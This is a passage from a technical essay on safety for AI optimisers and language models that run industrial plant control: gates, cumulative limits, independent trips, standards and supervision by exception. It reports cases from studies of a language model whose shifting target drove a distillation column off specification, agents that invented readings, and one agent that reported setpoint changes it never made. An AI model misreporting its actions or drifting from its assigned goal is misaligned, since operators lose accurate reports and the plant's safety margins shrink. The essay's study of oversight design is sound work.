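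This is a sensible rule, but σ measures how much the networks disagree, not how wrong they are. Ten networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem during development. The building's old rules had repeated many of the same settings throughout the historical data, so the models learned to ignore the actions and predict from the plant's state alone. Such models could agree closely and still be useless for deciding whether a new action is safe. The team wrote tests for whether predictions responded to an action as engineers expected, reduced the inputs to each prediction, and eventually trained only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control.

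Luo and colleagues make the same distinction as the table above. They treated the 59 action constraints as absolute, and BCOOLER could guarantee that it met them. It met the 24 measurement constraints only if its predictions were correct, and the building managers tolerated small violations. In the live trials, BCOOLER met the measurement constraints most of the time, about as often as the old rules did.

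Some constraints could be checked without prediction, using a record of past actions. For instance, to prevent wear, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every 2 hours. A model that predicted 15 minutes ahead could not help decide whether one chiller fewer would be enough for the next 2 hours, so the team moved that decision from the networks to a separate set of rules.

### When no action is allowed

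At some steps, every candidate action broke at least one constraint, so BCOOLER returned control to the old rules. The constraints themselves caused this. Facility managers can recognise a problem when they see one, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance as an inequality, and some limits used values that individual managers had picked.

Such a conflict is easy to create by accident. Suppose the invented plant gets a new rule that the setpoint must be 7 °C or lower when the equipment's heat load is high. If the setpoint is 8.5 °C when the load rises, the maximum move of 0.5 °C allows nothing below 8 °C, so no setpoint satisfies both rules. Each rule is reasonable on its own, and reviewers who checked them one at a time would have passed both.

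The BCOOLER team traced the conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to fix them. It also compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules, and found several cases where the old rules had taken an action that BCOOLER's constraints stopped it from choosing. Trane and the team then relaxed those constraints. Such comparisons are a good way to find limits that are too tight, because the plant has already run on the forbidden settings. They are weaker evidence that the relaxed limit is safe, because an optimiser may hold a setting for hours that the old rules used only briefly.

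An alternative is the soft bound, already common in MPC products. The gate lets the temperature exceed 10 °C by an amount ε, at a penalty that grows with ε, so there is always an answer. As Schoellig and colleagues explain, in well-behaved problems a large enough penalty keeps ε at zero whenever the original limit can be met. The penalties are hard to choose, because a manager would have to say how many kilowatt-hours a degree of excess temperature is worth. Luo and colleagues considered soft bounds for BCOOLER and found it very hard to get specific values from the people who ran the buildings.

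For the hypothetical plant, the better fix is probably to remove the limit on downward temperature changes. Making colder water uses more electricity but does not endanger the equipment, so there is little reason to slow the change.

### A language model behind a gate

Rosenthal ran a much harder test of a gate that relies on prediction, using the simulated distillation column where a language model wrote new targets every 5 minutes. The column should deliver a top product that is 99% pure and a bottom product that contains 1% of the lighter component. Rosenthal compared PID loops with fixed setpoints, a linear MPC, a language model that writes the two composition targets for the MPC, and the same language model behind a gate.

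The error measure is the *integral of absolute error* (IAE):

IAE = ∫ |composition − specification| dt

The measure sums the gap between the product's purity and its specification minute by minute, with deviations above and below specification counted equally. A product that stays one percentage point off specification for an hour scores 0.01 × 60 = 0.6.

Rosenthal tested 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition with ten random seeds each, and compared the 95th percentile of the error, which reflects bad runs more than typical ones. When the column had to reach its specification from a distance, the language model without a gate had an error of 58.55, against 162.08 for the MPC. When the column began on specification and the feed then changed, the language model's error was 3.90 and the MPC's was 0.38, with a confidence interval for the ratio that extends to 16.03. The language model's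 advantage at reaching targets is qualified because the MPC used a linear model, which fits the column poorly far from normal operation, and Rosenthal did not test a nonlinear one. A second language model also completed only 33 of its 800 runs on that task.

For each proposal, the gate simulated the column 30 minutes ahead from its current state with the proposed targets, and checked nine limits on compositions, liquid levels, flows and valve range. If the simulated column broke any limit, the gate blocked the proposal, used the last accepted targets instead, and logged the limit and the margin. The gate also blocked the proposal if the simulation failed to finish.

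The gate's main success was containing one failure. At one operating point, when the feed rate rose by 20%, the language model without the gate stopped controlling to the specification in 6 of 10 runs. The prompt told it to minimise error without making clear that the error was measured against the original specification, and the model began to treat the column's disturbed state as the target. As the bottom product became less pure, the model changed the target to match. In one run the lighter component was heading towards 69% of the bottom product, against a specification of 1%. The worst of the ten runs had an error of 11.46, equivalent to an average gap of 19 percentage points over an hour. With the gate, the worst-case error was 0.774, and the median fell from 6.40 to 0.49.

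Across a larger set of runs the gate intervened 590 times, and 534 of those interventions were unrelated to this failure. The top product's purity specification was 99%, and one of the nine limits capped its purity at the same value. After many changes in the feed, the MPC settled the purity between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above that cap, so the simulated copy broke the limit even when the language model proposed the specification itself. At one operating point with a low feed rate, the first proposal failed in all 50 runs, and the runs ended there because the gate had no earlier accepted target to substitute.

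The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of the danger averted. In 221 cases the gate blocked a proposal that already matched the specification and replaced it with the same value. In 51 it ended the run. In the remaining 318 it usefully replaced a harmful proposal with the specification, but the coincidence at 99% also triggered most of those interventions. Under normal operating conditions, in three of the five scenarios, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run, and the error was no higher than without the gate. The gate achieved this error by disconnecting the language model and leaving the MPC to hold a fixed specification.

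As a remedy, Rosenthal suggests placing the operating target slightly inside the limit, by more than the MPC's usual overshoot. That seems right and applies to any gate that checks predictions, but the study did not test it. All these results come from one author's simulation of a single column. The gate also made its predictions with an exact copy of that column, an advantage no real plant offers.

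### Drift through permitted moves

Rosenthal's gate contained the language model's failure only after the column had drifted. Each early proposal was slightly off, but its 30-minute simulation was stable and stayed within all nine limits with room to spare. The simulation kept the proposed target fixed, so it left out the later proposals that caused the harm.

The gate's substitute, the last accepted target, had the same weakness because it had also moved with the plant by the time the gate blocked a proposal, so it held the column in the wrong place. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to specification within the hour. In 7 of 48 interventions in a first round of tests, the gate also blocked the language model's own attempts to go back, because in simulation the return required a negative flow. This happened in none of 47 interventions when Rosenthal repeated the tests, so it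 may be uncommon.

The same thing can happen in the invented plant even if the optimiser's reasoning is sound. Suppose the optimiser raises the setpoint from 7 °C in three moves on a mild night, and its gate checks the range, the size of each move and a 30-minute prediction with the chillers running.

| Minute | New setpoint | Highest predicted temperature | Time to reach 10 °C if the chillers fail once the water is at the new setpoint |
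|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 °C | 7.5 °C | 25 minutes |
| 5 | 8 °C | 8 °C | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 8.5 °C | 8.5 °C | 15 minutes |

Every move is within the range, none exceeds 0.5 °C, and no prediction comes near 10 °C. But by minute 15, after allowing 6 minutes for a restart, operators have 9 minutes to respond, down from 24. The gate never compares the new position with the plant's position 15 minutes earlier.

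A limit on cumulative change makes that comparison:

a − (lowest setpoint in force during the last W minutes) ≤ C

With W = 60 and C = 1 °C, the gate allows the moves to 7.5 °C and 8 °C. It blocks the move to 8.5 °C from minute 10 until minute 60, when the last moment at 7 °C drops out of the window. For those 50 minutes, the margin stays at 20 minutes instead of falling to 15, and an operator who looks at the trend can see what is happening and step in.

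This limit slows drift but does not stop it. In the invented plant, the range stops the drift at 8.5 °C, but in a plant with a wide range, an optimiser that drifts by 1 °C an hour can still go a long way overnight. Stopping the drift requires a fixed reference point. The specification was an obvious one for Rosenthal's column, and a rule that the targets must stay within a small distance of it would have caught the failure early. That rule would have been an ordinary range limit, which is the easiest kind to guarantee, but it might also have removed some of the freedom that helped the language model to reach new targets.

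A gate could instead simulate the optimiser along with the plant, so that its prediction includes the next six proposals. This takes little compute for a trained policy, but a language model would need six more calls for every decision and may answer differently when the time comes. The predictive safety filter avoids that problem because it does not depend on the optimiser's later proposals. At every step, it checks only whether a route back exists after the proposed action. Rosenthal's gate checked that the column would stay within its limits for 30 minutes, but not that it could still return to specification. With that condition, the gate would probably have blocked the drift sooner, although after a 20% change in the feed it might also have blocked many harmless proposals.

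Removing the cause worked better than any of these measures. Rosenthal added one instruction to the prompt to clear up the ambiguity, and the failure went from occurring in 6 of 10 runs to none. The median error was 0.126, lower than with the gate. Rosenthal tested the instruction on only one language model, and a gate is still worthwhile for unforeseen failures.

### What tight limits cost

The most direct drawback of a limit is lost savings. Suppose the savings from warmer water in the invented plant are proportional to how far the setpoint is above 7 °C, and that a mild night lasts 8 hours. The cumulative limit delays the last half degree by 50 minutes, which loses about 3.5% of the savings. Lowering the top of the range from 8.5 to 8 °C would lose about 33%. The lower range protects the 20-minute margin all night, whereas the cumulative limit protects it for an hour. Engineers can reasonably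 choose either, but they should know that the lower range loses about ten times as much.

Joo and Kim's experiment applied a cumulative limit to real equipment. Of the 25 commands that the gate rejected, 9 exceeded the cumulative limit and only 1 exceeded the maximum step. In the temperature runs, the language model had to warm a test chamber by 0.6 °C, within a band of 0.3 to 0.9 °C. The chamber warms by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree of supply air. The permitted range of 6 °C would have allowed a rise of about 1 °C, but the cumulative limit of 3 °C capped it at about 0.5 °C, so the chamber could reach the lower part of the band but not the middle. One run ended after five rejections in a row, because the model kept requesting changes after it had used up its allowance. The limit worked as intended, but nobody had told the model that it made the assigned goal partly unattainable.

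Limits on commands can waste energy even when they are set correctly. At one of BCOOLER's sites, the water in the main supply pipe had a limit of 7.2 °C, but the chillers' thermometers read about 1 °C higher than the pipe's. BCOOLER learned to give the chillers a setpoint of 8.3 °C, which produced 7.2 °C in the pipe. A ceiling of 7.2 °C on the chiller setpoint would have seemed equivalent, but it would have made the water about a degree colder than necessary. If the chillers' thermometers had read low instead, the same ceiling would have let the water get too warm.

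Tight limits can also block recovery, a more serious problem because something has already gone wrong. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios on their simulated plant. Without any intervention, 18 ended in a plant stop. When the smallest of their four language models chose the corrective actions and nothing checked them, 13 did. Fixed checks on whether an action had evidence behind it, lay within the agent's authority and followed operating procedures reduced this to 7. When a language model judged the actions instead, there were 15 stops. A poor check can therefore be worse than none, either because it admits bad actions or because it rejects good ones.

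In 4 of the 20 scenarios, all involving a loss of cooling in the condenser, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single available action that would have saved the run, so changing the gate would not have helped. The simulation also made recovery easier than it would be on a real plant, because the simulated plant stood still while the language model decided and the check that predicted consequences used an exact model of the plant. On a real plant, proposals, rejections and second attempts would reduce the time left to recover.

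In the invented plant, the ordinary maximum move of 0.5 °C would delay the response to overheating. If the equipment starts to overheat with the setpoint at 8.5 °C, returning to 7 °C takes three moves and at least 10 minutes. A cumulative limit that counted movement in both directions would be worse, because the rise would already have used up the movement allowed for the return. The formula above avoids this by measuring only how far the setpoint has risen. One-sided limits like this are simple when one direction is clearly safer. In a distillation column, both too much and too little heat cause problems, so engineers have to work out in advance which state to retreat to and check that the plant can reach it.

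## Protection systems that do not depend on the optimiser

The limits in the previous section act on what the optimiser proposes. They do not help if the hypothetical plant's chillers stop while the optimiser's setpoint is a sensible 8 °C, or if a faulty thermometer makes the water look colder than it is. A safety instrumented system has to handle these cases.

Suppose the invented plant has such a system, with its own thermometer, a small logic unit and a circuit breaker. When that thermometer reads 10 °C, the breaker cuts power to the equipment that the water cools. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a *trip*. A trip stops production, so nobody wants frequent trips, but it works the same way whatever made the water warm.

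### Limits, gates and trips

| | What it watches | If the optimiser goes wrong | If the DCS or its sensors go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit inside the optimiser | Its own proposals | Can fail with it | Can fail too |
| Gate | Each proposed command | Still works | Can fail too |
| Trip system | The state of the plant | Still works | Still works, if it shares nothing with them |

A limit inside the optimiser may be a penalty in its score, a bound in its search or an instruction in its prompt. These limits are easy to add and often effective, but a retrained version may weigh the penalty differently, and nobody may notice until the plant gets warm. A gate that checks the optimiser's commands avoids that problem, but it usually reads the same measurements as the regulatory loops, and it cannot help when the chillers stop by themselves because there is no command to block.

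Trips can fail silently. If a trip has not been needed for two years, nobody can tell from normal operation whether it still works. Engineers therefore test each trip at intervals and rate it by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not act when needed.

### What independence requires

IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the main standard for trip systems in refineries, chemical works and similar plants. IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, as the current text of the standard's requirements. The 2003 edition, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety — Safety Instrumented Systems for the Process Industry Sector* (2009), starts from the position that an inherently safe process is usually the best protection and that protective systems deal with the remaining risk.

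Engineers arrange that protection in layers: regulatory loops, then alarms and the operators who respond to them, then the trip, and finally physical safeguards such as relief valves and containment walls. In a *layer of protection analysis*, they estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer fails to stop it. This is valid only if the failure of one layer does not make the next more likely to fail.

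The standard limits how much protection engineers may credit to the ordinary control system. According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy whose podcast goes through the standard clause by clause, they may credit a function in the control system with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, and may count at most two such functions in one accident scenario. A second DCS controller on hot standby does not count as redundancy. The same caps apply to a gate that runs on the DCS, so however carefully engineers write it, it can't replace a trip that fails one time in a hundred.

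Every part of the trip must also be separate from the control system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from a UK industry body, lists the parts to consider: the sensors, the logic unit, the wiring, and the final elements, which are the valves or breakers that act on the process. The valves are easy to overlook. If the cooling valve of the reactor described earlier jams nearly shut, the reactor overheats, and a trip that relies on opening the same valve is useless, but one that closes a separate valve on the feed still works.

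Complete physical separation of control and safety systems is becoming less common. The 61508 Association describes a range of designs. At one end, the two systems have separate networks, separate tools and often different suppliers. In the middle, they have separate logic units on a common network. At the other end, the same logic unit performs both functions. In 2017 the association called the first design a legacy concept, and said that the middle designs were increasingly common and the last was still rare. In the middle designs, staff often program both systems from a single engineering workstation with access controls.

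An optimiser adds a condition to this list. It must have no way to write to the trip's limit, logic or bypass switches, or to the workstation that can change them. The 61508 Association points out that engineers change the control system far more often than the safety system. Repeatedly retraining a learned optimiser widens that difference. A one-way link from the trip's thermometer to the gate lets the gate detect when the two thermometers disagree, and it does no harm if engineers build it so that a fault on the receiving side cannot travel back.

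### How an optimiser can raise the risk without touching the trip

Each time the plant reaches the trip's limit, it places a *demand* on the trip. For a trip that the plant seldom needs,

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the invented plant's chillers stop unexpectedly once a year. With the water at 7 °C, operators have 24 minutes to notice and order a restart. If they miss that deadline one time in ten, the demand rate on the trip is 0.1 a year. With the water at 8.5 °C they have 9 minutes, and if they miss that deadline half the time, the demand rate rises to 0.5 a year.

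| Setpoint | Demands per year | Probability of failure on demand | Accidents per year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 °C all year | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 8.5 °C for a third of the year | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.0023 | 430 years |
| 8.5 °C all year | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| 8.5 °C all year, better trip | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

In the third row the trip is the same device with the same test record as in the first, but accidents are five times as frequent because the optimiser used up the operators' time, which weakened a different layer of protection. Risk can therefore increase even when nobody has changed the safety system, and a procedure that reviews only changes to that system would miss the increase.

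The last row shows what it would take to bring the risk back down. The failure probability allowed for a trip of this type falls as the demand rate rises, according to a note from the Norwegian university NTNU. One way to lower the trip's failure probability is to test it more often. A hidden fault lasts on average for half the interval between tests, so the failure probability is roughly the rate of such faults times half the interval. If the trip develops a dangerous hidden fault once in 50 years and staff test it every year, the result is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. To reach 0.002, they would have to test it about every ten weeks.

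The simple product overstates the risk when demands are frequent, because an accident can happen only if the trip has already failed. If the trip develops a dangerous fault once in 50 years, these accidents cannot happen more often than that, however many demands there are. At 0.5 demands a year the correction is small, and a fuller calculation for the same trip gives 0.0043 accidents a year instead of 0.005.

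The assumed demand rate is often the least reliable number in the analysis. Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a small refinery's heater whose design team assumed, from past experience and planned maintenance, that low fuel-gas pressure would require a trip about once every 30 years. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, argues that the process industries cannot check such a prediction before the plant runs. It calculates that if real demands exceed the assumed rate, hazardous events can occur at nearly ten times the tolerable frequency even though the trip meets its design target. An optimiser makes the assumed rate less reliable, because the past experience behind it came from a plant under different control.

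Optimisers can also lower the demand rate. Fewer swings should mean fewer excursions to the limit, and some deployments have reportedly run more steadily. But whether the demand rate rises or falls depends on how much closer to the limit the company then moves the setpoint, and on rare events such as pump failures, which a steadier temperature does not prevent.

IEC 61511 requires companies to compare the demand rate in operation with the one they assumed. This comparison is necessary, but it is slow to detect a change. If demands in the invented plant rise from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, there is still about a 22% chance of seeing none in the next three years. Two or more demands in three years would be good evidence of a change, because the chance of that at the old rate is only about 4%. Even at the new rate, though, the chance is less than half.

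Engineers need an indicator that changes sooner than the count of demands. In the invented plant, they could record each day how many minutes the operators would have had to respond if the chillers had stopped. That number would fall on the first night at 8.5 °C, years before a difference in the count was visible. Engineers would still need the count, because the operators' success rate with 9 minutes to respond is a guess until they have had to respond that quickly.

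### Is it enough that the optimiser is never the only barrier?

People often defend closed-loop AI by saying that other safeguards always stand between it and an accident, as at Yokkaichi, where the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active. Keeping such safeguards is a sound design rule because no single error by the optimiser is then enough to cause harm. Their presence is a much weaker reason to think the risk is unchanged, since the optimiser may alter how often they are needed, and they may not be independent of one another.

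*Sensors.* Suppose that, to save money, the builders of the invented plant had the trip read the same thermometer as the controls. Once in 20 years, this thermometer drifts until it reads 2 °C low. At a setpoint of 7 °C, the water is then actually at 9 °C, which the equipment can stand. At a setpoint of 8.5 °C, the water is at 10.5 °C, but the trip reads 8.5 °C and does not act. At that setpoint, this fault alone causes 0.05 accidents a year, ten times the figure in the third row of the table. If the trip had a separate thermometer, the fault would only place a demand on the trip and would add 0.0005 accidents a year.

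Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a faulty pressure sensor. If the plant's protection had relied on that sensor, it would have received a reading of only about 2.8 bar when the true pressure reached the 4 bar limit.

Designers sometimes deliberately let an AI system and a protection system share sensors. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system for refuelling ships with hydrogen. Two learned models estimate the rate of a leak and forecast where the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration reaches the level at which hydrogen can burn. At that level, a conventional emergency shutdown stops the refuelling without any involvement from the AI. The shutdown's logic is separate, but it may use the same hydrogen sensors as the AI. Flehmig and colleagues argue that faults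 in the AI cannot compromise the shutdown, which seems right. However, a shared sensor that reads low could both make the forecast falsely reassuring and prevent the shutdown from triggering.

The 61508 Association warns that cyber risk grows with integration. In December 2025, CISA and its partners issued guidance that lists the bypassing of safety processes among the risks that AI brings to a plant. They prefer designs that push data out of the plant network without giving the AI standing access inwards. That suits an advisory optimiser, but a closed-loop optimiser needs at least one path in, which engineers have to restrict to the few setpoints that the gate accepts. This is harder if the optimiser runs on a remote server. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that existing safety and security standards were not written for feedback loops that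 run through the cloud, and that certifying the handover between remote and local control remains an unsolved problem.

*Alarm limits.* An alarm counts as protection only if it leaves time to act. In the invented plant, an alarm at 9 °C leaves 10 minutes before the temperature reaches the limit. Restarting the chillers takes 6 minutes, so the operators have 4 minutes to respond. If the optimiser is allowed to adjust alarm limits to reduce unnecessary alarms and raises this one to 9.5 °C, only 5 minutes remain, which is too little time to restart the chillers. The alarm still sounds and the screen looks the same, but the plant has lost a layer of protection. The simplest rule is that an optimiser may request a new alarm limit but may not set one.

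*Bypasses.* Staff sometimes switch a trip off for testing or repair, and sometimes because it keeps stopping production. One week a year without the trip raises its average probability of failure on demand from 0.01 to about 0.029. At 0.5 demands a year, accidents rise from 0.005 to 0.0145 a year, or one in 69 years. An optimiser that runs near the limit causes more shutdowns, including false ones from a noisy sensor, so staff are more tempted to bypass the trip. A gate that can read the state of the bypass can return the setpoint to 7 °C while the trip is off, which in this example reduces accidents to about 0.007 a year.

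The defence is therefore sound if the company can show that the other barrier shares nothing important with the optimiser, that it is switched on, and that it faces no more demands than its designers assumed. Few public accounts of learned optimisers give the number of demands.

### Standards and official advice

Most documents that deal specifically with AI in plant control are advisory, and the main binding EU laws have not fully taken effect. General process-safety law already applies, whatever software chooses the setpoints.

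The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. The agencies recommend caution with AI that acts directly on the process, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, they say companies should build in points at which people step in, such as a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor. They want the AI's actions logged under its own identity, separate from any person or ordinary machine. They also expect companies to add how the AI can fail, and how to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and emergency procedures.

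The agencies go further, advising that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants. This is consistent with what Joo and Kim saw when their agents invented readings. The agencies also advise limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop. Yokkaichi and Fadhili are hard to reconcile with this recommendation, unless a person who can take over at any moment counts as being in the loop.

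IEC 61511 and IEC 61508, the general standard behind it, matter more in practice, but a standard binds a company only where a law, a regulator or a contract adopts it. IEC 61508 grades safety functions in four integrity levels. A trip with a failure probability of 0.01 is at the strict end of level 1, and one with 0.002 is in level 2. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that the software part of the standard marks AI as not recommended from level 2 upwards, for reasons that include predictability and ease of testing. This applies to AI inside the safety function, not to an optimiser outside it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a new edition.

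ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the document closest to the optimiser's case, and is available in full as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it describes methods and sets no requirements. It classifies AI by how directly it can affect the safety function. At levels A and B, the AI works inside a safety system or helps to develop one. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. The report's example is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function, because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control".

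By that example, an optimiser that moves a plant closer to its limits belongs at level C, even if the trip is completely separate. Established risk-reduction methods are enough for any AI technology at level D, but at level C they are enough only for AI that engineers can develop and review under the existing standards. Deep learning models more likely fall into the two harder classes, and according to the report, there is no known adequate method for the hardest.

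Flehmig and colleagues put their hydrogen system at level D, but it is meant to lower the demand rate by letting operators act before the shutdown does. Level C looks like the better fit, although the case is milder than an optimiser's because the system is intended to reduce risk. In 2022 KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, objected more broadly in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the levels take no account of how dangerous the whole system is. A chiller and a chlorine plant could therefore receive the same label.

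A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is unfinished. Comments on the part with worked examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the document as a committee draft in October. The part on requirements should be directly relevant. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, its scope includes safety functions without AI that protect a system containing AI, which is the arrangement in the invented plant.

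### Binding law in the EU

The EU AI Act is law, but its obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed as high-risk in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU product-safety law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026. The delay was partly meant to allow the supporting standards to be ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

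The listed uses include AI as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This could cover a district-heating plant and perhaps a data centre's cooling. Ordinary chemical plants and refineries are not listed, so a column like the one at Yokkaichi would probably not be covered if it were in Europe.

Even for a plant on the list, much depends on whether the optimiser is a "safety component". In the Act's 2024 text, this means a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. An operator with an independent trip can argue that a failure of its optimiser endangers nobody. The demand-rate calculation supports the opposite argument, because the trip sometimes fails and the optimiser affects how often the plant needs it. Courts and regulators have not yet decided which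 argument is right.

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It mainly binds the makers of machines, such as a chiller supplier, and deals less with how a plant's owner chooses setpoints. Its requirements cover machine-learning components that perform safety functions and the protection of control systems against corruption. According to *Converging Safety and Security* (2026), the draft standard prEN 50742 sets out technical measures against corruption of safety-related data and control functions. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* treats the AI Act's application to machines as a special case under the amended rules, so the 2028 date may not apply to a chiller maker's products.

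## Supervision by exception

The risk figures in the previous section are based on operators noticing when the chillers stop and restarting them in time. In a plant with a closed-loop optimiser, operators no longer follow every setpoint change. They do other work and rely on an alert to call them back.

### In the loop, on the loop or absent

Under supervision by exception, the system makes changes without waiting for approval and calls people only under conditions that engineers set beforehand. This differs from unattended operation because someone on duty must receive the alert and have the authority and means to act on it. If the invented plant's alerts went to an engineer's inbox that nobody checked from Friday evening to Monday morning, the plant would be unattended for that time, even if the company called it supervised.

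People often describe approval as keeping a human "in the loop" and supervision by exception as keeping one "on the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of these phrases, separates a control loop, through which a person acts on the machine, from an information loop, through which a person knows what the machine is doing. Supervision by exception deliberately takes operators out of the control loop, and it works only if they stay in the information loop or can quickly return to it.

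### Why approval does not scale

An operator who needs 2 minutes to judge each of the hypothetical plant's 288 daily decisions properly would spend 9.6 hours a day on a single setpoint. With ten such optimisers, a request would arrive every 30 seconds.

A table of typical targets from the automation company Emerson says one operator should receive fewer than 288 alarms a day, and that more than 432 requires action. According to Chemical Engineering, plants base such figures on the EEMUA 191 guideline and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, and often copy them directly. If each request for approval counted as an alarm, one optimiser would use up an operator's whole daily allowance.

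The operator's approvals would also be a weak check. Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, because the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

### What can count as an exception

| Exception | Example in the invented plant | Weakness |
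|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | The gate rejects a move to 9 °C | Many blocks are harmless |
| Limit approached | The water passes 9 °C | The alert may come late |
| Low model confidence | Several models' forecasts differ by more than 0.5 °C | Models trained on the same data can agree and be wrong |
| Disagreement with the fallback controller | The optimiser asks for 8.5 °C where the old rules would hold 7 °C | The savings come from disagreeing |
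| Data fault | The latest temperature reading is ten minutes old | It covers only the faults that somebody thought to check for |
| Reversion | The fallback controller has taken over | The problem has already happened |

As with Rosenthal's gate, most blocked actions may have nothing to do with a real failure. Differences from the fallback controller are also hard to use as a warning, because an optimiser that always followed the old rules would save nothing. Engineers therefore have to pick out the unusual differences, such as a warmer setpoint while the equipment's heat load is rising.

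With a language model, it makes sense to also treat any mismatch between the changes the model reports and those the DCS recorded as an exception. In Joo and Kim's experiment, this check would have exposed the agent that reported five setpoint changes but made none.

The argument for supervising by exception is that nobody needs to watch every decision, provided that:

1. the system detects the cases that matter;
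2. the operator then has time to act;
3. the operator understands the situation;
4. the operator can still run the plant by hand.

All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the operator would rescue the plant only about two times in three.

### Detecting the cases that matter

Suppose that 1 decision in 1,000 needs a person to step in. A detector raises an alert for 95% of those decisions and, by mistake, for 2% of all the others. That sounds like a good detector, but over a day's 288 decisions it gives:

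real alerts = 288 × 0.001 × 0.95 ≈ 0.27

false alerts = 288 × 0.999 × 0.02 ≈ 5.75

The operator gets about 6 alerts a day, and fewer than 1 in 20 is real. A real one comes about every four days. The detector also misses about five cases a year. The next table varies these assumptions.

| | Alerts per day | Share that are real | Missed cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 6.0 | 1 in 22 | 5 |
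| Optimiser ten times as reliable | 5.8 | 1 in 210 | 0.5 |
| False alerts cut from 2% to 0.1% | 0.6 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| Less sensitive detector (catches 70%, false alerts 0.2%) | 0.8 | 1 in 4 | 32 |

As an optimiser becomes more reliable, each alert is less likely to be real, because real alerts become rarer while false ones continue. Cutting false alerts to 0.1% without losing any real ones takes a much better detector. Raising the threshold is an easier way to reduce false alerts, but in this example it makes missed cases six times as common.

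Six alerts a day is about 2% of the 288 that the alarm targets allow, so the invented plant would pass easily. But those targets limit how often alarms interrupt operators, and a plant could meet them even if every alarm were false. Alarm standards deal with credibility separately, through a review called rationalisation. As exida describes it, engineers decide whether each alarm is justified and record its cause, consequence, corrective action and the time available to respond. A detector whose alerts are false 21 times out of 22 would have trouble passing an honest review.

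Alerts are also rarely spread out evenly, so the averages hide bursts. One noisy sensor can set off a dozen alerts in an hour, and if several optimisers share one weather feed, a single bad reading could trigger alerts from all of them at once. Emerson's table therefore includes a limit of 10 alarms in any 10 minutes, which the plant should exceed less than 1% of the time. According to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, operators may manage 10 alarms in 10 minutes for short periods, but only if the alarms are simple.

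### Time to respond

If the invented plant's chillers stop, the alarm at 9 °C leaves the operator 4 minutes to hear it, find the cause and order a restart. That is probably enough for an operator at the screen who has dealt with this fault before, but not for one checking a pump in another building.

Changing which exception triggers an alert can gain more time than speeding up the operator's response. With the setpoint at 7 °C, the water takes 20 minutes to pass 9 °C after the chillers stop. An alert at 9 °C leaves the operator 4 minutes, an alert at 8.5 °C would leave 9, and an alert triggered by the stop itself would leave 24. Engineers should therefore tie alerts to causes where they can, and keep the temperature alarm for causes they did not foresee.

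Prediction is another way to gain time. In April 2026 Honeywell released the Experion Operations Assistant, which combines a site's historical data with live readings and uses language models to warn operators of coming problems. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, its predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm incidents would have occurred, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). In the invented plant, that would turn 4 minutes into 9 to 14. But this is the vendor's figure, reported without the number of false or missed predictions. Base rates matter here at least as much as for ordinary alerts, since a system that warns earlier usually has less evidence.

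Some processes are too fast for a person to intervene in time. Bainbridge advises that an operator can shut a plant down manually if the plant can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

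### Understanding the situation

According to Bainbridge, operators who run a plant by hand know the current readings and also keep a running set of predictions and decisions about what the process will do next. This picture takes time to build, and some operators arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who answers an alert in the invented plant has to form the same picture within the 4 minutes.

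Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for at most about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring them to keep a log does not help much, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

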